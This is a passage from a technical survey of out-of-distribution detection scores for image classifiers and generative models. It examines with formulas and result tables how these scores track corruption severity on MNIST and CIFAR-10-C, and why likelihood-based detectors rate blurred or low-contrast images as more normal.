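With $d = 100$ and $m = 400$, the score is 100 for a clean image, 80 at $c = 0.8$ and 125 at $c = 0.5$. Mild contrast loss therefore makes the image look more normal, and the score rises above that of the clean image only when the loss is severe. The score dips at first for any value of $m$.

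Müller and Hein divide the features by their length before computing the Mahalanobis distance, as Sun and colleagues do for nearest neighbours. This removes the dip but also cancels $c$, so a deformation that only shrinks the features doesn't change the score. Detection of blank and noise images still improved, presumably because their features also point in unusual directions.

The score also depends on which layer the detector uses. Lee, Lee and colleagues found that early layers often detected out-of-distribution images better than the last one. Their method averages each early feature over the whole image, so moving a digit sideways should barely change these features, while rotating it changes the mix of edge directions. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that noise mixed up known and new classes most in late layers, and defocus blur did so in early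 layers. A score from a single layer may therefore respond strongly to one corruption and weakly to another.

### Autoencoder reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. If the encoder is $A$, the decoder is $B$ and the image has $n$ pixel values, the score is the average squared error:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert x - B(A(x)) \rVert^2.$$

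The autoencoder trains only on normal images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

Noise is the easiest deformation for this score. A short code can't store random noise, so an ideal autoencoder would return the clean picture, and the error would equal the variance of the noise. For CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise, that variance is 0.0016 at level 1 and 0.01 at level 5, before clipping.

Blur should do the opposite, because autoencoders tend to lose fine detail and a blurred image has less of it to lose. The error can therefore fall as blur increases. Contrast loss can reduce the error more predictably. If the autoencoder is linear and rebuilds plain grey perfectly, halving an image's contrast halves every pixel's error and cuts the squared error to a quarter.

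A rotated or shifted MNIST digit should score high because its strokes are in unfamiliar places. But an autoencoder with a long enough code may learn to copy any stroke in any position, and would then miss both deformations.

### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns a probability density $p(x)$ over whole images, and the OOD score is $-\log p(x)$. One type, called a flow, uses a reversible function $g$ to turn an image into a list of numbers $z = g(x)$ with a simple known distribution $p_z$. As Nalisnick and colleagues set out, the log-likelihood is

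$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(g(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x} \right|.$$

The first term measures how ordinary the transformed image is, and the second accounts for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. Researchers often report the result in bits per dimension, which is roughly the number of bits needed to store each colour value using the model and is lower for more probable images.

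Likelihood should be extremely sensitive to noise. Nalisnick and colleagues' flow needed 3.46 bits per dimension for clean CIFAR-10 test images. The mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has a standard deviation of 0.04, or about 10 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Random values with that spread take about 5.4 bits each to store, so no model could average much less than that on the noisy images. Clipping pixel values to the 0 to 255 range reduces this figure slightly.

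Blur and contrast loss make pixels easier to predict from their neighbours, so they should raise an image's likelihood. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that likelihood rises as images get simpler and is highest for images of a single colour. Rotation should have little effect because it leaves a photograph's local texture much the same, though the edges it softens might raise the likelihood a little.

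### Disagreement among an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. If network $m$ of $M$ gives probabilities $p^{(m)}$, and $\bar{p}$ is their average, a common measure of disagreement is

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big).$$

Suppose two networks each give 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog". The entropy of their average is high, but each network's entropy is equally high, so $I$ is zero. If one network gives 100% to "cat" and the other gives 100% to "dog", the average is the same, but each network's entropy is zero, so $I$ is 0.69. $I$ therefore separates an ambiguous image, for which the networks give similar, spread-out probabilities, from an unfamiliar one, for which their predictions differ because training didn't determine the answer.

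Noise, blur and rotation should all increase disagreement at first, as images become less like those the networks learned to classify alike. Severe blur or contrast loss may then reduce disagreement if the networks all assign nearly equal probabilities to every class, or all predict the same default class. Disagreement also can't reveal mistakes that the networks share, so the score is zero if they all classify an upside-down 6 as a 9.

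### Training can hide a deformation

Researchers often augment their training data with altered copies of the images. Hendrycks and Gimpel used standard mirroring and cropping for their CIFAR networks. Cropping usually means adding a border to the image and cutting out a random window of the original size, which shifts the picture by a few pixels. The altered copy keeps the original image's label, so training pushes the network to give both the same output.

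If training on altered copies makes the features completely invariant to some deformation $t$, so that $\phi(t(x)) = \phi(x)$, no score computed from those features can change. This applies to MSP, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance, and to an ensemble of such networks. A flat severity curve for small shifts would then result from the training, and changing the score formula wouldn't fix it. Earlier layers may still retain some information about the shift. An autoencoder or generative model trained on unaltered images could also respond to it, but one trained on the same altered copies would learn that they are normal.

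Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, build a score around this kind of insensitivity on purpose:

$$r(x) = \Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x)^\top \nabla f(x).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's probability for its predicted class, $\nabla f$ is the rate at which that probability changes with each pixel, and $\Delta f$ measures how quickly those rates change. A separate model estimates $\nabla \log p$, the direction in which images become more probable. The score averages zero on the training distribution, and deformations that don't affect the classifier should keep that average at zero. In a test where the task was to predict the difference between two input numbers, adding the same amount to both left the score unchanged but greatly reduced the inputs' likelihood.

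On MNIST, Kozyra and Reinert's score stayed near zero as digits moved sideways but rose steadily as they rotated. This matched the network's accuracy, which held up under shifts and fell with rotation. The network did not need to train on shifted digits to handle them, because networks that scan an image with small filters can be insensitive to position by design. But the design doesn't guarantee this, and Mu and Gilmer's network had poor accuracy on shifted digits.

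Training can also preserve information about a deformation. Zhang and colleagues include a method that also trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated, so the network's features have to encode orientation. Its AUROC on similar new classes, 92.7%, was the best among the CIFAR-10 methods trained without outside images.

### Which scores do best in recent comparisons?

Kozyra and Reinert compared many of these scores on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. This table gives AUROC for detecting the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all corruptions, and for detecting five outside image collections:

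| Score | CIFAR-10-C | Outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 62.6% | 85.2% |
| TASTE | 61.9% | 76.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.5% | 82.9% |
| MSP | 61.2% | 80.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| ODIN | 55.0% | 76.4% |

Energy is highest in both columns, but it leads MSP by only 1.4 points on corrupted images. Szyc and colleagues found that results vary a lot between training runs, so the order of the top four probably means little. All the averages are low, and they may combine corruptions that a score detects well with others that it misses or rates as more normal.

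Other recent comparisons use new classes or outside images, not deformed ones. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks and found that dividing features by their length consistently improved Mahalanobis distance, which then outperformed the other scores they tried. Energy remains a strong score on CIFAR-10. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 90.0% for plain energy, compared with 82.9% for ASH-S and 85.2% for SCALE. Both of these methods rescale the features before computing energy, and both are strong on ImageNet.

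Guglielmo and Masana's own method had an AUROC of 90.2% and reduced FPR95 from 48% to 40%. It ranks an image's features from largest to smallest, replaces each value with the average value at that rank in the training images, and then computes energy as usual. Multiplying all the features by the same factor doesn't change their ranks, so this method, like nearest neighbours and Müller and Hein's version of Mahalanobis, discards the overall size of the features. That may help detect new classes, but it also removes what could be the clearest sign of lost contrast.

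## Do classifier-based scores track rising severity?

On average, a classifier becomes less confident as images get more deformed, so scores based on MSP or entropy rise with severity. But confidence tends to fall less than accuracy. The effect of severity on scores also varies so much between deformations that, by one common score, noisy photographs look more normal than clean ones.

### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

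In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large test of how confidence responds to increasing deformation. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, then rotated the test digits by increasing angles or shifted them sideways by increasing distances. Pixels shifted past one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. For CIFAR-10, they trained a 20-layer ResNet and tested it on 16 corruptions, each at five levels of severity.

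Ideally, a classifier's confidence would fall as much as its accuracy. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch between the two. It groups images by confidence, then averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. If a classifier is 90% confident on a group of images but right on only 70% of them, that group's gap is 20 percentage points.

Ovadia and colleagues also used the Brier score, which penalises both wrong answers and misplaced confidence:

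$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2.$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If a classifier gives 90% to one class and 10% to another, it scores 0.02 when the first is correct and 1.62 when the second is. (The paper's formula also divides by the number of classes, but its CIFAR-10 figures are too large for that version.)

On MNIST, accuracy fell by similar amounts for every training method, but the Brier scores differed. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages the predictions from many random draws, did best under strong deformation. This network had the lowest accuracy on clean digits, but was also the least confident and the least often confidently wrong. Most of the other networks were still highly confident when given typeface letters, so confidence doesn't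 necessarily keep falling as images get stranger.

On CIFAR-10, both accuracy and calibration got worse as severity rose. This table gives the spread of calibration error over the 80 corrupted test sets:

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| Dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% |

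Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant $T$, as ODIN does, but $T$ is chosen to give good probabilities on held-out clean images. It worked well on the mildest corruptions, but a quarter of the test sets had errors of 18% or more.

A single temperature $T$ can't calibrate confidence on both clean and corrupted images. Suppose the logits of a two-class network typically differ by 4 on clean images and 2 on blurred ones, with accuracies of 93.5% and 60%. Its confidence is then 98.2% on the clean images and 88.1% on the blurred ones. Setting $T = 1.5$ lowers confidence on clean images to 93.5%, which matches the accuracy, but confidence on blurred images only falls to 79.1%, which is still 19 points too high. Matching the accuracy on blurred images would take a $T$ of about 4.9, but confidence on clean images would then drop to 69%.

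The networks in an ensemble disagree more on corrupted photographs, which lowers the confidence of their average prediction. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, 0.30, compared with 0.39 for temperature scaling and 0.43 for the plain network. To test whether the ensemble did better only because it was bigger, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, but this didn't help at medium or high severity. Five networks were enough for most of the gain.

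Dropout switches off random units in the network and averages the predictions from many such runs. It also improved calibration, except when Ovadia and colleagues applied it only before the last layer. In that case the median error was 13.6%, slightly worse than for the plain network. This may be because the random versions all share the same earlier layers, so they compute the same features and differ only in how they use them.

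The methods ranked differently on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Variational inference was best on deformed digits, but its median calibration error on corrupted photographs was 6.4%, higher than for temperature scaling. This is a reason to be cautious about choosing a detector from tests on digits alone.

Confidence can track severity even when it is poorly calibrated, because tracking depends on how confidence ranks images, not on whether it equals accuracy. In the two-class example, the blurred images have lower confidence than the clean ones at any temperature, so a detector could separate them easily even when the confidence is 19 points too high. Temperature scaling wouldn't change the AUROC there, because dividing by a constant doesn't change the order of the gaps. With ten classes, it can change how confidence ranks the images, as ODIN does with a very large $T$.

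### Detection at each severity level

In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) trained VGG16, an older convolutional network, and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. They measured how well its confidence separates clean photographs from corrupted ones at each severity level, averaged over all 19 corruptions.

The measure is AUPR with clean images as the positives. Chance is 50% if each comparison uses the clean and corrupted sets in full, since they are the same size. These are the results for four training methods:

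| Training method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 56.4% | 61.9% | 65.9% | 69.9% | 75.0% |
| EDL | 54.8% | 59.0% | 62.5% | 65.9% | 70.2% |
| F-EDL | 59.0% | 65.1% | 69.5% | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| DAPPr | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.8% | 74.3% | 79.7% |

The cross-entropy row uses the usual training loss, and its score is one minus MSP. EDL (evidential deep learning) trains a network to output an amount of evidence for each class, and F-EDL is a more flexible version of it. DAPPr is Ni and colleagues' own method.

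A DAPPr network outputs a number $\alpha_k$ greater than 1 for each class, and its probability for class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all ten numbers. If nine of them are close to 1, lowering the tenth from 91 to 11 reduces the top probability from about 91% to about 55%. Weaker evidence for the top class therefore lowers confidence even when no other class gains evidence. With softmax, by contrast, an equal drop in every logit leaves confidence unchanged.

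The kind of output can't fully explain DAPPr's results, because EDL has the same kind and does worse than cross-entropy at every level. The training loss also matters. DAPPr's loss penalises evidence for wrong classes, and removing that penalty worsened detection of out-of-distribution images in Ni and colleagues' tests on photographs of birds and dogs.

AUPR rises with each increase in severity for all four methods, so on average these scores track severity. Severity affects AUPR more than the choice of method does. DAPPr at level 3 does about as well as cross-entropy at level 4, and at level 1 no method is more than nine points above chance.

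The average over 19 corruptions could increase even if the scores for a few of them stayed flat or fell, so the table doesn't show that scores rise for every corruption or every image.

### What an average over 19 corruptions hides

Kozyra and Reinert report AUROC separately for each corruption. They used a ResNet-18 that had already learned from ImageNet, and trained it on CIFAR-10 for five more epochs. They don't separate the severity levels, but their results show how much each score depends on the type of corruption:

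| Corruption | MSP | Energy | ODIN | Mahalanobis | TASTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 69.5% | 72.1% | 80.2% | 58.4% | 68.5% |
| Fog | 62.2% | 63.6% | 68.8% | 53.5% | 64.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 61.7% | 61.4% | 64.6% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 63.4% | 65.1% | 44.0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Impulse noise | 70.2% | 73.1% | 47.8% | 72.3% | 68.1% |
| Brightness | 53.2% | 53.9% | 49.3% | 53.6% | 53.7% |

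ODIN averages 55% over all 19 corruptions, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but its results vary widely by corruption. On contrast loss, it beats the next-best of these scores by eight points. It falls below 50% on seven corruptions, including all four kinds of noise. With Gaussian noise, it rates the noisy photograph as more normal than the clean one in 56% of pairs. Likelihood and reconstruction error can also rank images in the wrong order, but mainly when the images are blurred or simplified.

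Some of these results fit the formulas behind the scores. ODIN depends on the average gap between logits, which should shrink as contrast drops. Mahalanobis distance can fall at first as severity rises, which may be why it does poorly on contrast loss and fog. ODIN's failure on noise was harder to predict. A plausible cause is that noise makes confidence more sensitive to small pixel changes, so ODIN's small change to the pixels raises confidence for noisy images more than it does for clean ones.

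All five scores are close to chance on brightness, probably because the network recognises a brightened image of a horse almost as easily as the original and gives similar outputs for both.

Kozyra and Reinert also tested the length of $\nabla \log p$ alone, the part of TASTE that comes from a separate model of the images and doesn't use the classifier. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10-C was 63.6%, higher than that of any complete detector they compared, so the classifier seems to discard some evidence of corruption. The measure did poorly at detecting images from other collections, where its average AUROC was 44.5%, compared with 76.5% for the full TASTE score.

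The corruptions rank differently by ease of detection on CIFAR-10-P, the set of gradually changing frames. Rotation is the easiest to detect, with an AUROC of 70.1% for MSP and 73.5% for energy. Sideways shifts have AUROCs of 65.2% and 68.8%. For Gaussian noise, the MSP AUROC drops from 63.4% on CIFAR-10-C to 50.7% here because the noise in these frames is very faint. Saying that a score "detects noise" therefore makes little sense without giving the noise's strength.

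These figures come from one network, so small differences in the table may not hold for another training run. But ODIN's lead on contrast loss and its reversals on noise are larger and form a consistent pattern.

### Swollen and rotated digits

Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tracked scores over a wider range of deformation in *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They took the first 500 MNIST test digits and used the Morpho-MNIST software to swell part of each digit's strokes. They kept the strength of the swelling fixed and increased its radius from 3 to 14 pixels, half the width of the image.

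One study compared its own model, DistGP, with DUQ, OVA-DM and OVNNI. DistGP is built from Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. DUQ and OVA-DM classify an image by its distance from each class in the last layer, and OVNNI uses classifiers that each separate one class from all the others. For every model, the study recorded the entropy of the predicted probabilities and the model's own uncertainty measure.

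All four special measures indicated steadily greater uncertainty as the swelling grew, but the entropy of DUQ and OVA-DM stayed flat or fell. The same network could therefore pass or fail the test on the same swollen digits, depending on which measure a researcher used as the score.

One likely reason is that turning distances into probabilities discards how far the image is from the classes overall. Suppose a model measures an image's closeness to two classes as 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 90% and 10%. If swelling reduces both closeness values tenfold, to 0.09 and 0.01, the probabilities and their entropy don't change. A score based on closeness would change strongly.

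Tracking deformation steadily and detecting images of a different kind are also separate abilities. Popescu and colleagues tested the same four models on notMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces. OVNNI's special measure moved steadily as digits swelled, but its AUROC for separating notMNIST from MNIST was only 55%. OVA-DM's entropy, which did not rise with swelling, reached 73%.

Popescu and colleagues also rotated a 6 through a full circle. The special measures of all four models indicated more uncertainty between about 40 and 160 degrees, and again between about 240 and 320 degrees. Near 180 degrees the image looks like a 9, so they expected uncertainty to return towards its starting level. Entropy also rose and fell clearly with the angle for DistGP and OVNNI, but was fairly stable for DUQ and OVA-DM.

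Kozyra and Reinert found a steady rise with rotation partly because they stopped earlier, at 90 degrees in either direction, so no 6 became a 9. They also reported the average score over the MNIST test set at each angle, which doesn't show how often an individual digit's score fell.

Their contrasting result for shifted digits, where the average score stayed near zero, also depended on the set-up. They placed each digit on a larger 64 x 64 background so that no strokes would leave the frame, and their network averaged its last feature maps over all positions. Moving a digit therefore barely changed the input to the final layers. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, cyclic shifts could split a digit across opposite sides of the image, which is a more serious change than moving it.

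### Testing for a steady response

"The score rises with severity" can mean that the average over many images rises, or that the score rises for each image. A rising average is enough for monitoring a large batch from one camera, but sorting individual photographs from mildest to worst requires the score to rise for each one.

To measure both, a researcher can follow the same images through every level. Let $s_{i,l}$ be the OOD score of image $i$ at level $l$, where level 0 is the clean image. Here is an invented example with three digits:

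| Image | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The last row is the severity curve, the average score at each level, and it rises in equal steps. AUROC against the clean images also rises, from 72% at level 1 to 78% at level 2 and 89% at level 3. But image A is the only one whose score follows the same pattern as the average.

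Rank correlation measures how closely one image's scores follow the order of the levels. For $n$ levels, counting the clean image, and no tied scores, Spearman's version is

$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{6\sum_l d_{i,l}^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_{i,l}$ is the difference between the rank of level $l$ and the rank of its score. Image A has a correlation of 1. Image B's scores have ranks 1, 4, 3 and 2, so the squared differences add up to 8 and the correlation is $1 - 48/60 = 0.2$. For image C it is 0.6. The average is 0.6, whereas the severity curve on its own has a correlation of 1.

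The share of reversals is easier to interpret. It is the proportion of steps from one level to the next at which the score falls:

$$R = \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[s_{i,l} < s_{i,l-1}],$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $L$ is the number of deformed levels, and the bracket counts 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. Images B and C each fall twice, so $R$ is 4 out of 9, or 44%. Scores in random order would give about 50%, with an average rank correlation of about zero.

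AUROC is still needed alongside these measures, because a score can rise steadily with severity and still hardly separate deformed images from clean ones. Suppose a score rises by 0.01 at every level for every image. There would be no reversals and the rank correlation would be 1, but if clean images already range from 0.1 to 0.9, AUROC would be close to 50%. A low AUROC, such as the 53% for MSP on brightness, could come from a small, steady rise in every image or from an erratic response. The share of reversals would help distinguish the two.

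CIFAR-10-C is convenient for testing whether scores track severity because it has the same photographs at every severity level. Researchers should report results for each corruption separately, since ODIN's good response to contrast loss and its reversed response to noise would partly cancel out in an average.

Some reversals come from the test images. If the code draws new random noise at each severity level, one draw may happen to disturb the score more than the next, stronger one. Drawing one noise pattern per image and scaling it up avoids this. Levels can also be too close together to expect a rise. With motion blur at levels 3 and 4, for example, about half the images could show a fall even if the detector works properly. Setting a margin and ignoring smaller falls also helps, because a drop from 0.500 to 0.499 has no practical importance.

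For rotated digits, the simplest precaution is to stop at 90 degrees. Researchers who want to test all 360 degrees should plot each digit class separately, and should not treat the fall in score when a 6 turns into a 9 as a reversal.

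## Why do some detectors rate blurred images as more normal than clean ones?

Many generative models, which learn how probable an image is, show a stronger reversal than ODIN does on noise. They rate a photograph as more normal the more it is blurred.

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, trained several generative models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C. Two of the models are flows, which compute an exact likelihood. Glow is a widely used flow that models the whole image. CovariateFlow, their own design, models only the fine detail in an image, given a smoothed copy of it. In the table below, the OOD score for both is the negative log-likelihood, so an improbable image counts as abnormal. The figures are AUROCs for separating corrupted images from clean ones:

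| Model | Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | Gaussian blur | 44.3% | 21.3% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 5.2% |
| Glow | Contrast | 39.2% | 20.9% | 14.9% | 8.8% | 2.2% |
| CovariateFlow | Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CovariateFlow | Gaussian blur | 42.1% | 16.4% | 10.5% | 7.4% | 4.4% |
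| CovariateFlow | Contrast | 31.2% | 11.0% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.5% |

An AUROC near zero means the score separates the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. With contrast loss at level 5, CovariateFlow rates the washed-out photograph as more normal than the clean one in 99.5% of pairs.

Flipping the sign of the score would turn that 0.5% into 99.5%, but it would also turn the 100% for noise into zero. CovariateFlow's mean AUROC over all 19 corruptions is 58%, which obscures the problem, as the average does for ODIN.

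### Why simple images get high likelihoods

The reversal first drew attention in tests with whole data sets. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The model gave the house numbers much higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10's own test images, at 2.39 bits per dimension compared with 3.46, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Images of a single colour received even higher likelihoods, at 0.59 bits per dimension. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, likewise gave higher likelihoods to MNIST digits. However, a flow model trained on SVHN did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

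Flows trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the photographs. Two other types of generative model did the same, and averaging the likelihoods of five flows barely changed the result. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the problem to how much the pixels vary. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but a smaller spread. For a simplified flow, they showed that the smaller spread alone should raise the likelihood, whatever the model's weights. When they reduced the contrast of both sets by moving the pixels towards mid-grey, the likelihoods rose.

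Blur mainly reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels. These differences strongly affect normalizing flows, which learn local pixel correlations that are not specific to the training images, according to *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*.

Blur shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels and noise enlarges them, so they have opposite effects on a model's likelihood. Suppose these differences are typically 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model treats them as following a bell curve. A difference $\delta$ then adds $\delta^2/(2 \times 0.05^2)$ to the negative log-likelihood, which is 0.5 on average. A blur that halves every difference reduces this average to 0.125, while Gaussian noise at level 5 raises it to 4.5 by adding an independent error to each pixel. Either change is large when summed over thousands of pixels.

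*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* directly tested how an image's simplicity affects its likelihood. It started with random noise and replaced square blocks of pixels with their averages, using larger and larger blocks until the image was a single colour. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods as the blocks grew. Across a dozen data sets, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed file size was below -0.9, so sorting the images from smallest to largest file would put them in almost the same order as sorting them from highest to lowest likelihood.

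### The most probable image almost never occurs

Even a perfect model can give its highest likelihoods to images that it would almost never generate, so these results don't necessarily mean the model was badly trained. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads. Yet we would usually see about 600 heads, because an enormous number of sequences have about 600 heads and only one has 1,000.

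The same thing happens with images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 x 32 x 3 = 3,072 pixel values. Suppose each is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 (mid-grey) and standard deviation 1. If $r$ is the image's distance from the all-grey image, its log-likelihood is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{3072}{2}\log(2\pi) - \frac{r^2}{2}.$$

On average $r^2$ is 3,072, so the last term is about -1,536. Halving the contrast halves $r$, which changes the term to -384 and raises the log-likelihood by 1,152 nats (natural-log units). The log-likelihood of ordinary images from this distribution has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{3072/2} \approx 39$ nats, so the low-contrast image is about 29 standard deviations above the average.

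Images near the centre almost never occur because the volume there is so small. In 3,072 dimensions, halving the distance from the centre divides the available volume by $2^{3072}$, a loss of 2,129 nats that outweighs the 1,152-nat gain in log density. Nearly all samples therefore lie in a thin shell about 55 units from the centre ($\sqrt{3072}$). *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) gives this as the reason in-distribution images often have low likelihoods.

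### Reconstruction error can fall too

Blur can similarly lower an autoencoder's reconstruction error by removing fine detail that the autoencoder would have failed to reproduce. If that detail has a standard deviation of 0.06, losing it gives a mean squared error of 0.0036. A blur that halves this standard deviation cuts the error to 0.0009, while adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the clean image raises it to 0.0136.

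Viviers and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over its codes. Its score combined reconstruction quality with how unusual the code was. As severity rose from level 1 to level 5, AUROC rose from 64% to 98% for Gaussian noise but fell from 43% to 10% for blur and from 24% to 0% for contrast loss.

Not every reconstruction method has this problem. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and to use it as a detector, one adds some noise to the test image and lets the model restore it. When Viviers and colleagues compared the restored image with the test image using another network's features, AUROC for blur rose from 51% to 99%, probably because the model adds sharp detail that the blurred image lacked, so the two no longer match. The same detector's AUROC on contrast loss stayed near 50% at every level.

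### Typicality

If normal images have likelihoods within a certain range, a detector can flag those that are too high as well as those that are too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test of this kind. For a batch of $M$ images, the score is

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H} \right|,$$

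where $\hat{H}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. In the bell-curve example, a single low-contrast image would score about 1,152, while most ordinary images would score below 80.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that wrongly flagged about 1% of normal batches, the test caught 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. But it works only when the likelihoods differ. For a flow trained on photographs of faces, CIFAR-10 images had almost the same likelihoods as the faces. Their average likelihood was closer to the training set's than the average for held-out faces was, so any threshold that caught them would also have rejected the held-out faces.

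Deformed images could pass the test in a similar way. Blur raises the likelihood and noise lowers it, so an image with the right amount of both could score as typical. Blur alone could also make some photographs look more normal. For example, a picture of dense leaves has an unusually low likelihood, and a little blur would bring it closer to the average.

### Subtracting complexity

The input-complexity paper keeps a one-sided score but corrects it for simplicity:

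$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

Here $L(x)$ is the size of the losslessly compressed image, and both terms are in bits per dimension. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.5 bits under the flow and 4.5 in the compressed file, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.8. The photograph scores -1.0 and the house number -0.4, so the house number now rates as more abnormal. The score compares the flow with a general-purpose compressor, and the flow's advantage should be greatest on images like those in its training set.

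With Glow, the correction raised AUROC on house numbers from 8% to 95% and on MNIST digits from 0.1% to 100%. It helped less on sets that resemble CIFAR-10, such as CIFAR-100, where AUROC rose from 58% to 74%.

For deformed photographs, subtracting compressed file size from the score may just move the reversal from blur to another corruption. Viviers and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder with this kind of score. AUROC rose from 55% at level 1 to 79% at level 5 for blur, and from 60% to 96% for contrast loss, but stayed between 10% and 12% for Gaussian noise. Noise makes the compressed file much larger, which lowers the score. The model's training, which was meant to make it prioritize image content, could also contribute to the failure. Results for shot noise were erratic, with an AUROC of 21% at level 4 and 80% at level 5.

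### CovariateFlow and the normalized score distance

CovariateFlow is based on the idea that most deformations change the relationship between an image's fine detail and its broad shapes. It blurs the image slightly to get a smooth part $x_L$, subtracts this from the original to get the detail $x_H$, and learns the conditional likelihood $p(x_H|x_L)$. The model has fewer than a million parameters, compared with 44 million for the Glow model in the same tests.

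But the first table shows that this doesn't stop the reversal, because blur still raises the conditional likelihood. As before, this is probably because detail varies around zero, so having no detail is close to the most probable case, even if it rarely occurs.

The improvement comes from changing the score. Viviers and colleagues also measure the length of the gradient $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, which is how strongly the log-likelihood responds to small changes in the pixels. They call this "typicality", but it is a different measure from the 2019 test. They then combine the two in the normalized score distance:

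$$\text{NSD}(x) = \left|\frac{\log p(x)-\mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right| + \left|\frac{\lVert\nabla_x \log p(x)\rVert-\mu_T}{\sigma_T}\right|.$$

The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from normal images. If an image's log-likelihood is 3 standard deviations too high and its gradient length is 2 too low, its score is 5. These are the AUROCs averaged over the five severity levels:

| Model and score | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Contrast | JPEG | All 19 |
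|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 100% | 19% | 17% | 42% | 58% |
| Glow, gradient length | 0% | 71% | 73% | 84% | 42% |
| Glow, NSD | 100% | 63% | 67% | 58% | 69% |
| CovariateFlow, likelihood | 100% | 16% | 10% | 48% | 58% |
| CovariateFlow, gradient length | 2% | 77% | 80% | 58% | 46% |
| CovariateFlow, NSD | 100% | 74% | 80% | 47% | 75% |

Used alone, gradient length mostly reverses the problem, since its results on noise, blur and contrast are close to what we would get by flipping the sign of the likelihood. The two are equivalent in the bell-curve example because the gradient's length is $r$. They differ more on real images, where Glow's gradient length detects JPEG compression much better than its likelihood does with either sign.

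NSD detects both noise and blur because it measures deviations in both directions. Modelling detail separately also helps, but only with NSD. When Viviers and colleagues gave their flow the whole image, NSD averaged 68%. It averaged 66% when they supplied only the detail, and 75% when they supplied the detail and the smooth part separately. Plain likelihood stayed between 57% and 58% in all three versions.

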